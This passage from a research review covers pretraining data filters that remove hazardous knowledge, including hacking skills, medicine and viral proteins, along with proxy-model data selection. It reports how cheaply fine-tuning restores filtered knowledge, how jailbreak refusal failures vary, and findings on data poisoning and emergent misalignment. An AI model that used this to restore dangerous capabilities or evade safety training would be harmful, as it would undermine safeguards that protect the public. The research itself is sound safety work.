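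The hypothesis fits the main results, but the experiments behind it differ in much more than the kind of text they removed. The models in *Safety Pretraining* and the 4chan experiment had 1 to 1.7 billion parameters and received further training to make them safer, whereas the Deep Ignorance models had 6.9 billion and no instruction training. The tests on the smaller models measured what they would write, while the Deep Ignorance tests measured whether a model could pick the right answer. Any of these differences could explain part of the contrast.

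Some earlier results also go against a strict version of the hypothesis. Longpre and colleagues' strictest toxicity filter halved toxic output, and removing writing about AI made Tice and colleagues' models less likely to choose misaligned actions, even after post-training. So filters can change behaviour, and the hypothesis is more convincing as a claim about how long the change lasts, because restoring a tendency takes far less text than restoring a body of facts.

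In a direct test, developers would train three models of the same size with the same procedure: one on data without a set of scientific facts, one on data without a kind of behaviour, and one on all the data. They would then fine-tune the first two on what they had missed and count the tokens each needed to catch up with the third. No one has published such a comparison at the scale of Deep Ignorance.

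### Kimi K3.1 Pro and hacking skills

Hacking requires some specific facts, but much of it is the general skill of reading and writing code, which developers want to keep. In October 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot tried to remove the hacking knowledge while keeping the coding skill, before releasing the weights of its largest model.

Moonshot AI noticed that its Kimi K3.1 Pro model got steadily better at exploiting software flaws as post-training grew, according to Maier's (2026) summary of the company's account in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*. The company traced this to security content in the general midtraining data and security tasks in reinforcement learning. It removed both and kept the general coding tasks. These cuts probably did not touch the original pretraining data, because Moonshot's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a version of the earlier Kimi K3 with much more post-training.

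Moonshot then compared the released model with a version trained without the cuts. Each model had to exploit recently disclosed flaws in real software, in a controlled environment. The version without the cuts solved 90.5% of the tasks within three attempts, and the released model solved 81.0%. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Kimi K3 had solved 33.3% and that DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model, solved 85.7%.

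The cuts removed 9.5 of the 57.2 points that the model would otherwise have gained over K3, about a sixth. The effect on a single attempt may have been somewhat larger. If all tasks were equally hard and the attempts independent, success rates of 90.5% and 81.0% in three attempts would correspond to about 54% and 42% in one. These estimates are rough because real tasks vary in difficulty. Still, allowing several attempts narrows the measured gap between models that both score near the top of the scale.

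Most of the ability survived, as one would expect if it came largely from general coding. Some of it may also have come from security text in K3's original pretraining data. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026) quotes the company's more modest aim of not releasing weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". A model that still solves 81% of the tasks can meet that aim if closed models do better.

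The comparison is of limited use for learning how to score data. Maier, Constantin and AsiaOne describe what Moonshot removed but not how it found it, and they give no error rates for the selection. Moonshot could have used a classifier, a keyword list or the labels of whole sources. It also changed the training text and the reinforcement learning tasks together, so the 9.5 points can't be divided between them. Training a model with the text removed but the reinforcement learning tasks unchanged would have shown whether the data filter had an effect by itself.

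Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights have been on the model-sharing platform Hugging Face since early November, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). Outside researchers can therefore test how much security text it takes to restore the model's hacking skills, as O'Brien and colleagues did for biology.

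## Removing medical knowledge token by token

The weapons filters removed whole documents, and each experiment trained target models of only one size. Those experiments therefore can't show how a filter's effect depends on the accuracy of the scorer or the size of the target. Rathi and Radford varied both. They tried to keep models from learning medicine while preserving their knowledge of nearby subjects, especially biology. They used medicine as a stand-in for weapons knowledge because they could not afford to train models large enough to have dangerous abilities.

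They scored single tokens because medical facts are scattered across the web. Their scorer found medical tokens in about 77% of the documents in FineWeb-Edu, their pretraining corpus. Their document classifier flagged only 18% of documents, and about half of the tokens in those were not medical. A filter that deletes whole documents therefore removes a lot of non-medical text and still leaves medical text in the documents it keeps.

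### Labelling tokens with a sparse autoencoder

No existing dataset had every medical token labelled, so Rathi and Radford made one using a sparse autoencoder. This is a network that represents a language model's activations as a combination of features, only a few of which are active on any one token. Many features correspond to a recognisable subject, such as general health information or research on a particular drug.

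They used an existing autoencoder with about 16,000 features, built for Google's Gemma 2 9B model. Claude 3.5 Haiku described each feature, and Claude Sonnet 4 used the descriptions to judge which features were medical. Dropping features with poorly fitting descriptions left 600 medical ones. They marked a token as medical if at least two of these features were far more active than usual (four standard deviations above the mean). They then added any neighbouring token with at least one medical feature active at any level, and repeated this until no more tokens qualified. In "insert the catheter", perhaps only "catheter" passes the first test, but the second step can add the other two words.

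Running a 9-billion-parameter model over the whole corpus would have taken too much computation, so the researchers used it to label a sample of academic papers and web pages. They then used 8.2 million of the labelled tokens, half of them medical, to train scorers that need less computation. Their best scorers are linear probes on the activations of a pair of small language models. One model reads left to right and the other right to left, so together they cover the context on both sides of a token.

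The table shows how well each scorer matched the autoencoder's labels. The first F1 column covers a mix of papers and web pages, and the second covers only pages from FineWeb-Edu.

| Model under the probe | F1, mixed text | F1, web pages |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ModernBERT-large (395M parameters) | 0.794 | 0.812 |
| Small BERT-style model (65M) | 0.808 | 0.834 |
| Pair of 61M models | 0.830 | 0.880 |
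| The same, with half the training text from PubMed | 0.834 | 0.877 |
| Pair of 113M models | 0.844 | 0.885 |
| Pair of 224M models | 0.856 | 0.894 |

All the models except ModernBERT were trained from scratch on FineWeb-Edu, alone or mixed with medical papers from PubMed. The pair of 61M models has 122 million parameters in total, under a third as many as ModernBERT, but performs clearly better. The final pair has about 448 million in total, so it is no smaller than ModernBERT. The comparison may put ModernBERT at a slight disadvantage, because a linear probe leaves the model unchanged, whereas O'Brien and colleagues trained theirs for the task.

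Rathi and Radford then filtered the corpus with each of these scorers, setting thresholds so that every filter hid exactly 20% of tokens, and trained target models of up to 521 million parameters. The more accurate scorers made better filters, unlike in the experiment by Chen and colleagues. The difference may be because the medical test included pages from the corpus itself and not just synthetic documents.

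### Hiding tokens from the target model

Deleting single words, unlike deleting whole pages, would leave broken sentences, so Rathi and Radford tried two alternatives. With loss masking, the target model still reads the medical tokens but is not trained to predict them. Token removal also masks the loss, but it replaces each medical token with a special marker so the model never sees the original. Loss masking keeps sentences intact, which helps the model predict the harmless words that follow, but the model may still learn something about medical words from reading them.

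The target models had from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, and larger models were trained on more text. Using models with 521 million parameters, the researchers compared filters that removed from 3% to 50% of tokens. For the same increase in error on medical articles, token filters harmed performance on biology less than document filters did.

To compare models of different sizes, they converted each filtered model's increase in loss on medical text into a compute slowdown. This is the compute used to train the filtered model divided by the compute an unfiltered model would need to reach the same loss. They read the second amount from a log-log plot of the unfiltered models' medical loss against their training compute. For the 1.8-billion-parameter models, the slowdown was over 7,000 with token removal and about 30 with document filtering, and both figures had grown with model size.

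The 7,000-fold slowdown is much less certain than the 30-fold one. When training text grows in proportion to model size, compute grows roughly with the square of the size. A 30-fold slowdown therefore means that the filtered model predicts medical text about as well as an unfiltered model 5.5 times smaller, with about 330 million parameters. A 7,000-fold slowdown corresponds to a model 84 times smaller, with about 22 million. The smallest target model in the study had 61 million, so the 7,000 figure appears to depend on extending the curve below that size.

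A high loss on medical text can also make a model seem to know less than it does. If training never adjusts a model to predict "catheter", the model will give that word a very low probability even where the context makes it obvious. For this reason, *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025), which removes knowledge by a different method, adjusts the output probabilities before measuring loss. Rathi and Radford also used the autoencoder method to decide which tokens in the test articles to count, so the filter and the test would both miss any medical text that the method overlooks.

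The question tests avoid most of these problems. On two sets of medical exam questions, the largest filtered models scored close to chance. Token filtering slightly lowered scores in biology and had no noticeable effect on other subjects. Claude Sonnet 4 also graded the models' answers to common health questions. Token filtering made the answers at least ten times less correct, and document filtering had a milder effect. When asked how adults get botulism, the unfiltered model answered contaminated food, while the model trained with loss masking answered bullying and social media.

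### Refusing questions about an unfamiliar subject

In *Safety Pretraining* and the 4chan experiment, models without unsafe text in their training data were sometimes harder to make safe. Rathi and Radford checked whether the same was true of medicine by training their largest models to refuse health questions and answer ordinary ones. The model trained with token removal refused new health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing notably more ordinary questions. The document-filtered model refused ordinary questions almost as often as health questions.

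They suggest that a model can easily separate words it has been trained on from words it hasn't. But abuse consists largely of ordinary words, so a model has to recognise how a speaker is using them. If so, a filtered model should also have trouble with distinctions within medicine. In a further test, probes on token-filtered models were indeed much worse than probes on unfiltered ones at telling neurology papers from infectious disease papers. A developer could therefore train such a model to refuse medicine as a whole, but probably not to refuse one branch and discuss another.

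### Errors in the scorer

Rathi and Radford tested how much scoring errors matter by randomly flipping some of their best scorer's labels between medical and non-medical. The scorer already disagreed with the autoencoder on 11% of tokens, so flipping a share r of its labels gives a total error rate of 0.11(1 − r) + 0.89r. Flipping one label in ten raises the rate to about 19%. The slowdown fell most with the first few errors and less with each further increase in the error rate.

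Random flips let a little of every medical subject past the filter, but real scorers don't make their mistakes at random. A scorer that had never learned to recognise tropical diseases might have a low overall error rate but would still let through nearly everything on that subject. The target model could then learn it almost as if there were no filter.

A developer can compensate for missed tokens by lowering the threshold, which raises recall but lowers precision. In models of up to 521 million parameters, hiding more tokens gave a better combination of high medical loss and low loss on other text, provided the model was large enough. A strict filter removes nearly all the medical text but only part of the rest, and larger models can learn other subjects from what remains. Stricter filtering still made these models somewhat worse on everything. Rathi and Radford conclude that even a poor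 scorer can make an effective filter, but in this experiment they lowered the threshold only for their best scorer.

*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) gives an example with a weaker document scorer, which had an F1 of 0.78 on pages from the corpus. At the threshold with the best F1, 15% of medical documents would have stayed in the training data. Glarou and Jaggi lowered the threshold until the filter removed 20% of all tokens. This caught 99% of medical documents, but fewer than half of the removed documents were medical. The target models' loss on general web text hardly changed, but that text included only documents that had passed the filter, so the test could not measure the effect of removing harmless documents that resembled medical ones. On biology questions, the filtered models did worse than unfiltered ones at all four model sizes.

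### Training a scorer on poor labels

For many subjects, no autoencoder has suitable features, so Rathi and Radford also tried coarser labels. Claude Sonnet 4 labelled whole documents or sentences, and every token received the label of its document or sentence. Many of these token labels are wrong, since a medical article also contains ordinary words. Yet token scorers trained on the coarser labels were only slightly less accurate than those trained on token-level labels. Filters based on the coarser labels also worked nearly as well in target models of up to 521 million parameters, though the gap widened with model size.

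In another experiment, the researchers trained a strong scorer on labels from weak ones. They built the weak scorers on a 13-million-parameter version of their paired model, using up to half of the labelled data. The weak scorers labelled the other half, and the strong scorer, a probe on the 224-million-parameter pair, learned from those labels. The strong scorer was more accurate than the weak one when they scored tokens, but consistently less accurate when they scored documents.

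The number of labels may explain part of this. Half of the training data contains about four million labelled tokens but only about 64,000 documents, so a token scorer has far more examples over which a teacher's mistakes can average out. The token result is encouraging for subjects where good labels are scarce, but the researchers measured only label accuracy and did not train target models on data filtered by these strong scorers.

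### Restoring medical knowledge

Rathi and Radford fine-tuned their models on PubMed articles to restore the missing medical knowledge, as O'Brien and colleagues did for biology, until each model predicted such articles as well as the unfiltered model did. They compared the filters with RMU, an unlearning method that disrupts a trained model's activations on a chosen subject. At 1.8 billion parameters, undoing token removal took 13 times as many tokens as undoing RMU, compared with 3 times as many for loss masking and 1.5 times as many for document filtering. Token removal therefore took nearly nine times as many tokens to undo as document filtering.

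Glarou and Jaggi repeated the comparison with their own scorers and found a much smaller difference. The table shows how many PubMed tokens it took to bring each model to the unfiltered model's loss:

| Target model | Document filter | Token removal | Document filter and suppression |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 113M | 130,000 | 160,000 | 390,000 |
| 224M | 120,000 | 180,000 | 470,000 |
| 521M | 120,000 | 180,000 | 1,580,000 |
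| 1,030M | 100,000 | 230,000 | 2,090,000 |

Token removal was only 1.3 to 2.2 times as durable here, perhaps because the document filter was so strict and the largest model was smaller than Rathi and Radford's. Still, the advantage tended to grow with model size in both studies.

All these amounts are tiny. The 230,000 tokens in the last row are about 0.001% of that model's pretraining data, or the length of a few dozen research papers. No model could learn medicine from so little text. Most of the recovery probably came from raising the probability of medical words and learning the style of PubMed articles. The unfiltered model had no special training in that style either. The test therefore probably overstates how easily medical knowledge comes back, much as the 7,000-fold slowdown overstates how much medical knowledge the filter removed.

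The last column of the table shows a method that uses the scores twice. After filtering, Glarou and Jaggi trained the model, once every 50 training steps, to make text from some of the removed documents less probable. Any harmless document in this set would train the model against harmless text, so they selected the set with a high threshold, which gave 94% precision but only 51% recall.

### Larger models and missed examples

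Rathi and Radford want to remove the tokens that improve medical ability. They admit that medical content is only a substitute for those tokens, but they take the strong effects on their largest models as a sign that it works well. The results show that hiding medical tokens has a large effect, but hiding other tokens might have as large an effect. A direct test would be to hide an equal number of tokens chosen by influence scores, which Rathi and Radford suggest as a future method, and compare the trained models.

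They also worry that the trend could reverse in much larger models, which may learn a dangerous skill from the few examples that a filter misses. Shilov and colleagues found that missed examples matter even in models with 64 million parameters. They trained the models on children's stories in English and Spanish and tried to filter out the Spanish. When the filter missed even a small share of the Spanish stories, the model became much better at predicting Spanish.

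The problem could get worse with scale because larger models usually train on more text. A filter that misses 1% of medical documents lets through ten times as many when the corpus is ten times larger. Shilov and colleagues point to research on data poisoning, in which the number of malicious examples needed to change a model's behaviour stayed roughly constant as models grew. If the same is true of knowledge, larger models will need more accurate scorers. However, attackers design poisoned examples to have a strong effect, so a stray paragraph about medicine may affect a model much less.

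So far, the trend has not reversed. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) trained models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters and found that the gap between filtered and unfiltered models on the removed subjects kept widening as models grew. But they mostly identified the text to remove by its source, such as a collection of virology papers. When only part of the data had labels, filtering removed far less ability than their own method, which confines each subject to a separate part of the network.

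### Protein models filtered by virus family

*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) studied filtering without a learned score. Protein language models learn to fill in missing amino acids in protein sequences, and biologists use them for tasks such as predicting how a mutation will affect a protein. The models could also help someone design a dangerous virus. Public databases record which organism each protein comes from, so the researchers could filter by virus family and host. This largely separates the effect of removing data from the effect of a scorer's mistakes.

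The models had 8 million to 3 billion parameters and were trained on about 50 million protein sequences. The narrowest filter removed proteins from virus families that infect humans, which made up 0.11% of the data. The broadest removed all viral proteins and any others with similar sequences, which made up 4.8%.

Filtering had a larger effect on larger models, as in the medical experiments. From the smallest model to the largest, the correlation between predicted and measured effects of mutations in viral proteins rose by 0.196 without a filter, but by only 0.071 when all viral proteins were filtered out. For non-viral proteins, it rose by 0.23 in both cases. The effect of stricter filters also grew more with model size. Even so, at 650 million parameters, removing 42 times as many sequences made the damage to viral predictions only 1.6 times as large.

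The filter's effect varied widely between viruses. In the 3-billion-parameter model, retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, accounted for about three quarters of the damage to sequence prediction. Predictions about mutations in the influenza family hardly changed. The unfiltered models were best at predicting retroviruses, so their performance had the furthest to fall there. A filter can therefore look effective on average but have little effect on predictions about a particular virus that worries a developer. Each model was trained only once, so the smaller differences are uncertain.

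Fine-tuning on the missing viral proteins restored the average performance at every model size. For the largest model, this took 12 to 20 hours on one H100 GPU and cost between $47 and $79. The sequences are public, so an attacker would have no trouble finding them, whereas O'Brien and colleagues expect finding the data to be an attacker's main obstacle for text about weapons.

Larger protein models took more computation to restore, and more fine-tuning tokens as a share of their pretraining tokens. Rathi and Radford found that this share fell as their medical models grew. The difference may be due mainly to the training budgets. Maiwald and colleagues trained every protein model on the same 315 billion tokens, whereas the larger medical models trained on more text than the smaller ones, so the same amount of fine-tuning was a smaller share of it.

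## Small training runs that choose data for larger models

The filters described so far score the text, and researchers then train a target model to find out whether the scores were useful. Developers can also train a small model on each of several candidate datasets, then train the large model on the dataset whose small model did best. Nobody has to define quality or label pages, but the method depends on the small models ranking the datasets in the same order as the large model would, even if they perform worse overall.

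Developers usually shrink the model and the amount of text together, so training a model a tenth of the size takes about a hundredth of the compute.

### Ten very different datasets

Besides image classifiers, Khaddaj and colleagues trained language models on ten datasets. Six were a general mixture, two collections of scientific papers, a set of books, Wikipedia, and Markdown files from code repositories. The other four were web pages picked by automatic selection methods, one of them run in reverse to pick the pages expected to hurt performance most.

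The largest model had 760 million parameters, and the proxies started at about 40 million. The researchers measured every model's loss on C4, the Pile and four language tests: SQuAD (reading comprehension), LAMBADA (predicting the last word of a passage), HellaSwag (choosing the most plausible continuation) and TriviaQA (general knowledge). For each test set, they checked how closely the small models' losses tracked those of the large models across the ten datasets.

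Proxies with 57 million parameters took 175 times less compute than the large models, and their losses generally correlated strongly with the large models' losses. The smallest proxies took 370 times less compute, and their losses still correlated strongly on four test sets but less so on SQuAD and TriviaQA. On individual questions, the small and large models' losses moved together for the great majority of HellaSwag questions but often did not for SQuAD questions, even with the 57-million-parameter proxies.

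This was a fairly easy test. A model of any size will probably be worse at trivia if it is trained only on Markdown files than if it is trained on Wikipedia, and a few such extreme datasets can produce a high correlation across a set of ten. Developers more often have to choose between two versions of the same web text.

### Twenty-five realistic choices

*DataDecide* (Magnusson, Tai and colleagues, 2025) tested such choices with 25 data recipes built from well-known collections such as C4, FineWeb and Dolma. Many differ only in a filter threshold, or in whether they include code or Reddit posts. Several apply the FineWeb-Edu classifier to the same web pages at different levels of strictness. The team trained models of 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, with three random seeds for each size and recipe. Training all 1,050 models took about 820,000 H100 GPU hours.

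Decision accuracy is the share of recipe pairs in which the small models and the larger models agree on the better recipe. The 25 recipes form 300 pairs, and the better recipe in each pair is the one whose 1-billion-parameter models had the higher average accuracy on ten multiple-choice tests. Models with 150 million parameters, which take about 2% of the compute, picked the better recipe in about 80% of pairs, so they were wrong about roughly 60. Some of these mistakes probably matter little, because the two recipes gave nearly the same results. For some recipes, accuracy on most tests varied between runs of the 1-billion-parameter model with a standard deviation of up to two points, so it is uncertain which recipe is better in close pairs.

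Agreement rose steadily with the logarithm of the compute, but it depended heavily on the test. Small models could rank recipes for ARC-Easy, the school science test, with 100,000 times less compute than the target models. HellaSwag needed far more compute. For BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the only models that did much better than chance were partly trained versions of the target models. A test works well when the differences between recipes are large compared with the variation between training runs of the same recipe. At 150 million parameters, ARC-Easy results were widely spread and MMLU results varied little between runs, and both tests were easy to predict.

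Training at a single small size can't show that one data recipe starts behind another and later overtakes it. In principle, a developer can detect this by training at several sizes and extrapolating. Magnusson and colleagues fitted a curve that predicts loss from compute C, L(C) = A/C^α + E, where E is the loss that no amount of compute removes. They used a second, S-shaped curve to convert loss into accuracy. They tried eight versions of this method, and none led to better decisions than training at a single small size with the same compute. The fitted trends often crossed, but the researchers found it hard to tell real crossings from noise. Until extrapolation improves, a developer is probably better off using its compute for one larger proxy size than for a series of small ones.

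Proxies can also be too small. *Olmix* (2026) used small models to choose how much text to take from each source. Rankings from models with 15 million parameters or more had a correlation of about 0.89 with those from 1-billion-parameter models. With 1-million-parameter models, the correlation fell to 0.73.

The best mixture can change with model size even when small and large models' results correlate highly across many mixtures. In *Capacity-Aware Mixture Law Enables Efficient LLM Data Optimization* (2026), the best share of knowledge-rich text grew with model size, while the best shares of mathematics and code shrank. A developer using small models could therefore rule out the poor mixtures correctly and still choose too much code for the large model. The developer can guard against this by comparing the few best mixtures again at a larger size.

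### Useful results from models that guess

A small model can be useful for comparing datasets on a test even if it scores no better than chance. Accuracy measures only whether the right answer got the highest probability. If a better dataset raises the probability of the right answer from 2% to 4% while a wrong answer stays at 10%, accuracy doesn't change. In the experiments of Khaddaj and colleagues, small models did no better than guessing on HellaSwag and on COPA, a test of cause and effect, but their losses on both tests still correlated strongly with the large models' losses.

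Magnusson and colleagues compared five ways of scoring the small models while still judging the large ones by accuracy. At small sizes, the average probability of the correct answer and the total probability of all the listed answers, right and wrong, each did at least as well as any other measure. With measures like these, more than 80% of pairwise choices were correct for MMLU, ARC, HellaSwag and two coding tests when the small models used 0.01% of the target's compute, which corresponds to about 10 million parameters. Small models scored by accuracy were nearly useless for the coding tests.

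Accuracy tended to predict better than the two probability measures once the proxy used more than about a tenth of the target's compute. On two mathematics tests, no measure of the small models predicted the large models' accuracy much better than chance. The small models could predict the probability that the large models assigned to correct answers, but that may not be useful to a developer who cares about correct solutions.

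The total probability can't measure whether a model can identify the correct answer, because it includes the probabilities of the wrong answers. Magnusson and colleagues suggest that it reflects how much text on the test's subject the model was trained on. A model trained on a lot of chemistry text will give higher probabilities to chemical terms, including those in the wrong answers. Small models' success may therefore come partly from predicting whether a dataset covers the test's subject.

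### How the learning rate can reverse a ranking

Magnusson's team trained all models of the same size with the same settings, so that only the data would differ. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, object that companies don't train their final models this way. After one team has chosen the data, another tunes the training settings to suit it. The best dataset is therefore the one that gives the best model when the settings are tuned for it, and a comparison at fixed settings may favour whichever dataset suits those settings.

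The learning rate mattered most. Wang and colleagues trained a 125-million-parameter GPT-2 on DCLM, a widely used collection of filtered web pages, and on a version of DCLM with a stricter limit on repeated phrases. They used two similar learning rates, both close to the best for the model. DCLM gave lower loss and higher benchmark accuracy at the lower rate, but the stricter version was better on both measures at the slightly higher rate.

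The same problem arose with quality filtering. The researchers mixed web pages that resembled Wikipedia with pages that did not, in six proportions, and measured loss on the Pile. At a learning rate of 0.003, the mixture with 30% of the less Wikipedia-like pages had the lowest loss. When each mixture had its own best learning rate, the one with 50% of those pages had the lowest loss, by more than 0.05, so the fixed rate had understated the value of text that a quality filter would remove.

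A single training step is enough to show how this happens. Let g be the gradient of the loss on a training dataset, h the gradient of the loss on the validation text used for the comparison, and η the learning rate. The step changes the parameters by −ηg. A Taylor expansion to second order gives the resulting change in validation loss:

change ≈ −η(h·g) + (η²/2)(gᵀHg)

H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the validation loss, which describes how the slope changes as the parameters move. With a = h·g and b = gᵀHg, the change in validation loss is −ηa + η²b/2.

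The first term measures gradient alignment, using the same product as influence scores. It is large when a step that helps on the training data also helps on the validation text. The second term measures curvature. When b is positive, lengthening the step helps less and less, and a step that is too long overshoots and increases the loss. When η is very small, η² is negligible beside it, so only a affects the ranking of the datasets. As η grows, b matters more, and two datasets swap places in the ranking at η = 2(a₁ − a₂)/(b₁ − b₂), provided this is positive.

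Suppose dataset A has a = 1.0 and b = 10, and dataset B has a = 0.6 and b = 4. These invented values give the following reductions in validation loss:

| Learning rate | Reduction with A | Reduction with B | Better dataset |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01 | 0.0095 | 0.0058 | A |
| 0.10 | 0.0500 | 0.0400 | A |
| 0.15 | 0.0375 | 0.0450 | B |
| 0.20 | 0.0000 | 0.0400 | B |

The ranking of A and B changes at a learning rate of 2 × 0.4/6, or about 0.13. The best learning rate for a dataset is a/b, which is 0.10 for A and 0.15 for B. At those rates, A reduces the loss by 0.050 and B by 0.045, so A is the better dataset. A developer who compared them at 0.15 would choose B, because that rate is ideal for B and too high for A.

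Real training computes each gradient from a small batch of examples, which adds noise. This noise increases b in the expected change in loss by tr(HΣ)/m, where m is the batch size and Σ describes how much the gradients vary between examples. A dataset with more varied gradients may therefore do worse relative to others as the learning rate rises, even if its average gradient is just as well aligned.

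### Training the proxy at a tiny learning rate

Wang and colleagues recommend training the proxy at a learning rate 10 to 100 times lower than usual, typically between 0.000001 and 0.00001 for language models. The resulting proxy is a poor language model because its parameters hardly change, but its ranking of the data depends mostly on gradient alignment.

The researchers tested this on 23 recipes: ten mixtures of the Pile, three web collections, the six quality mixtures, and four versions of DCLM with stricter limits on repetition. They tuned the target models' learning rate, batch size and weight decay separately for each recipe. The project took more than 20,000 training runs, including those for the proxies.

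When the proxies were trained at standard learning rates, the Spearman correlation between their rankings of data recipes and the ranking of a tuned 774-million-parameter GPT-2 was below 0.75. At rates under 0.0001, the correlation was above 0.92 for all three kinds of proxy, which had between 70 million and 125 million parameters. It was above 0.95 between the 125-million-parameter GPT-2 and a tuned 1-billion-parameter Pythia model. If the proxy used a standard rate, a team that trained large models only on its few highest-ranked recipes could have a loss more than 0.25 above the best possible. This gap was consistently smaller with a tiny rate.

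Rankings also varied less between random seeds at the low learning rate, so developers may need fewer repeated runs. They may also be able to stop runs early, since one proxy's ranking already had a correlation above 0.95 with the target's after 3,000 of 11,000 steps. Changing the batch size or weight decay made little difference as long as the learning rate was small.

To check their explanation, the researchers added up the gradient alignment over the first 2,000 training steps. At small learning rates, the totals for a small and a large GPT-2 correlated above 0.98 across the recipes. At higher rates, the proxy's loss correlated below 0.4 with the tuned target's loss, but the proxy's total alignment still predicted the target's loss with a correlation of about 0.88. This is good evidence that alignment transfers between sizes and that the other effects of a high learning rate obscure it.

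The one-step calculation doesn't explain why datasets should rank in the same order at a tiny learning rate as they do after tuning. If b for dataset B were 3 instead of 4, B's best reduction would be 0.060, making B the better dataset after tuning, but a proxy trained at a tiny rate would still rank A first. Wang and colleagues prove that the two orders match for random feature models, which are simple networks in which only the last layer learns. The proof requires a wide enough network, noise-free data and enough steps for training to converge. A language model trained at a tiny rate is far from converging, so for language models the evidence that the orders match is only experimental.

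The choice of validation text may have helped too. Gradient alignment largely reflects how similar the training text is to the validation text. The main ranking used loss on the Pile, and ten of the 23 recipes consisted of text from the Pile. Those recipes may have done well at every model size because they resembled the validation text. But the tiny learning rate also improved the correlations on nearly all of the separate subject areas and benchmarks, so this can't be the whole explanation. The experiments also used each training text only once. A dataset that looks good on one pass may do less well when a developer repeats it.

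The objection about fixed settings also applies to the 80% figure from Magnusson and colleagues, who used the same settings for every recipe at a given size, in both the proxy and target models. Their figure measures how well small models predict larger ones when neither is tuned to the recipe. It could be higher or lower if the target models were tuned to each recipe.

### Selecting single examples with a smaller model

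Gradient alignment transfers between model sizes, so a small model's gradients might also identify which individual examples will help a larger model. Khaddaj and colleagues tested this with TRAK, which uses gradients to estimate each training example's effect. Besides the ImageNet experiment described earlier, they ran one on CIFAR-10, a dataset of smaller images. The CIFAR-10 scores became much worse only when the proxy was more than 1,000 times smaller than the larger model.

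For language, the researchers used the scores to build training sets. Their method, DsDm, estimates how much each candidate example would change the loss on a chosen task, then keeps the examples that should reduce it most. They scored the candidates with proxies of 125 million to 760 million parameters and trained a 760-million-parameter model on each selection. For comparison, they also trained models on random selections of the same size. On SQuAD and LAMBADA, every DsDm selection gave much higher accuracy than random data. The benefit began to shrink only when the proxy used about a quarter of the target model's training compute.

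Even so, the method takes a lot of compute, because it needs a gradient for every candidate. By the researchers' estimates, scoring their pool of 80 million examples with the 125-million-parameter proxy takes about 4.3 × 10²⁰ operations, about six times as many as training the 760-million-parameter target. But for an 8-billion-parameter model trained on the whole pool, the same scores would add only about 5% to the training compute. Scoring the pool with the 8-billion-parameter model's own gradients would take 3.5 times as much compute as training it. The experiment doesn't show, however, whether scores from such a small proxy would still be useful for a model 64 times larger.

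### Toxicity, refusal and honesty

These studies measured loss and ability, and their largest target models had about 1 billion parameters. In *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research*, König, Pawelczyk and colleagues (2026) point out that small runs alone can't establish that a result holds at a larger size, so someone has to train larger models to check. They cite a case in which developers accurately predicted the performance of a 67-billion-parameter model from runs with 1,000 times less compute. But they also cite several reports that such predictions fail when the mix of training data changes, as it does when a developer compares datasets.

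No published study appears to have tested whether small models rank datasets by toxicity, refusal or honesty in the same order as larger ones. In their introduction, Khaddaj and colleagues give the effect of removing a data source on toxicity as an example of what developers want to know, but they did not measure it. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (2026) compares social bias across the 25 recipes from Magnusson's team, using one 1-billion-parameter model for each recipe and no smaller ones. OpenAI came closer to testing transfer when it repeated the experiment by Tice and colleagues, but it also changed the training method, so the differences in results may not be due to model size.

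Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) report the most relevant measurements of refusal in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*. They took the 1-billion-parameter models for all 25 recipes, with three pretraining runs for each, and made two safety-trained versions of every model using the same training but different seeds. They then measured how often each of the resulting 150 models failed to refuse harmful requests in 3,212 jailbreak prompts.

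The data recipe accounted for 49% of the variance in this failure rate, the pretraining run for 32%, and the seed used in safety training for the remaining 19%. So the choice of pretraining data still affects refusal after identical safety training. But when the researchers compared two recipes using one model of each, the ranking was the reverse of the one based on all six models 23.4% of the time. Model size was the same throughout, so a developer who saw the same share of reversals with a smaller proxy could not attribute them to its size.

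The 49% figure also limits how well a proxy could appear to do. As in the earlier invented example, an equally noisy proxy could reach a correlation of at most about 0.5 when each recipe has one run. Averaging three pretraining runs per recipe for both models would raise this limit to about 0.74. These limits are rough, because the 95% interval for the recipe's share runs from 12% to 70%.

Chang and colleagues also tested models with 150 million and 300 million parameters, but for only one recipe, so they could not check whether recipes rank the same at different sizes. That experiment looks feasible, because Magnusson's team has released small models for all 25 recipes. Researchers could give these models the same safety training and compare their refusal rates with those of the larger models. Toxicity would be easier to test, because that requires only continuations from the pretrained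 models.

The techniques that improved predictions of ability may not work for properties such as honesty. The total probability of all the answers, right and wrong, was one of the best measures at small sizes, but a model that has read a lot about deception might give higher probabilities to both honest and deceptive answers. A test of honesty has to compare the probabilities of the two kinds of answer, and measures that penalised probability on wrong answers were less predictive in very small models. Tiny learning rates are also a difficulty, because a proxy that has barely learned to write may not be able to learn when to refuse.

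## Harmfulness scores and influence scores on bad-advice data

Research on emergent misalignment had mostly divided fine-tuning data into good and bad examples, without testing whether some bad examples do more damage than others. Comparing whole datasets can't show this either. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) scored each example of wrong advice for harmfulness, using a moderation classifier, and for its estimated contribution to the trained model's misbehaviour. They then filtered the data with each score and retrained.

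### The bad advice and the judge

Paulo and colleagues used three datasets of wrong advice, on cars, careers and education, from *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). GPT-4o had written 6,000 user requests in each field, with correct and incorrect answers. The researchers trained on 5,900 wrong answers from each dataset and kept the other 100 for testing. Most of their experiments used OLMo 3 7B, an open model already trained to follow instructions. They trained only an adapter, a small set of added weights, for one pass through the data.

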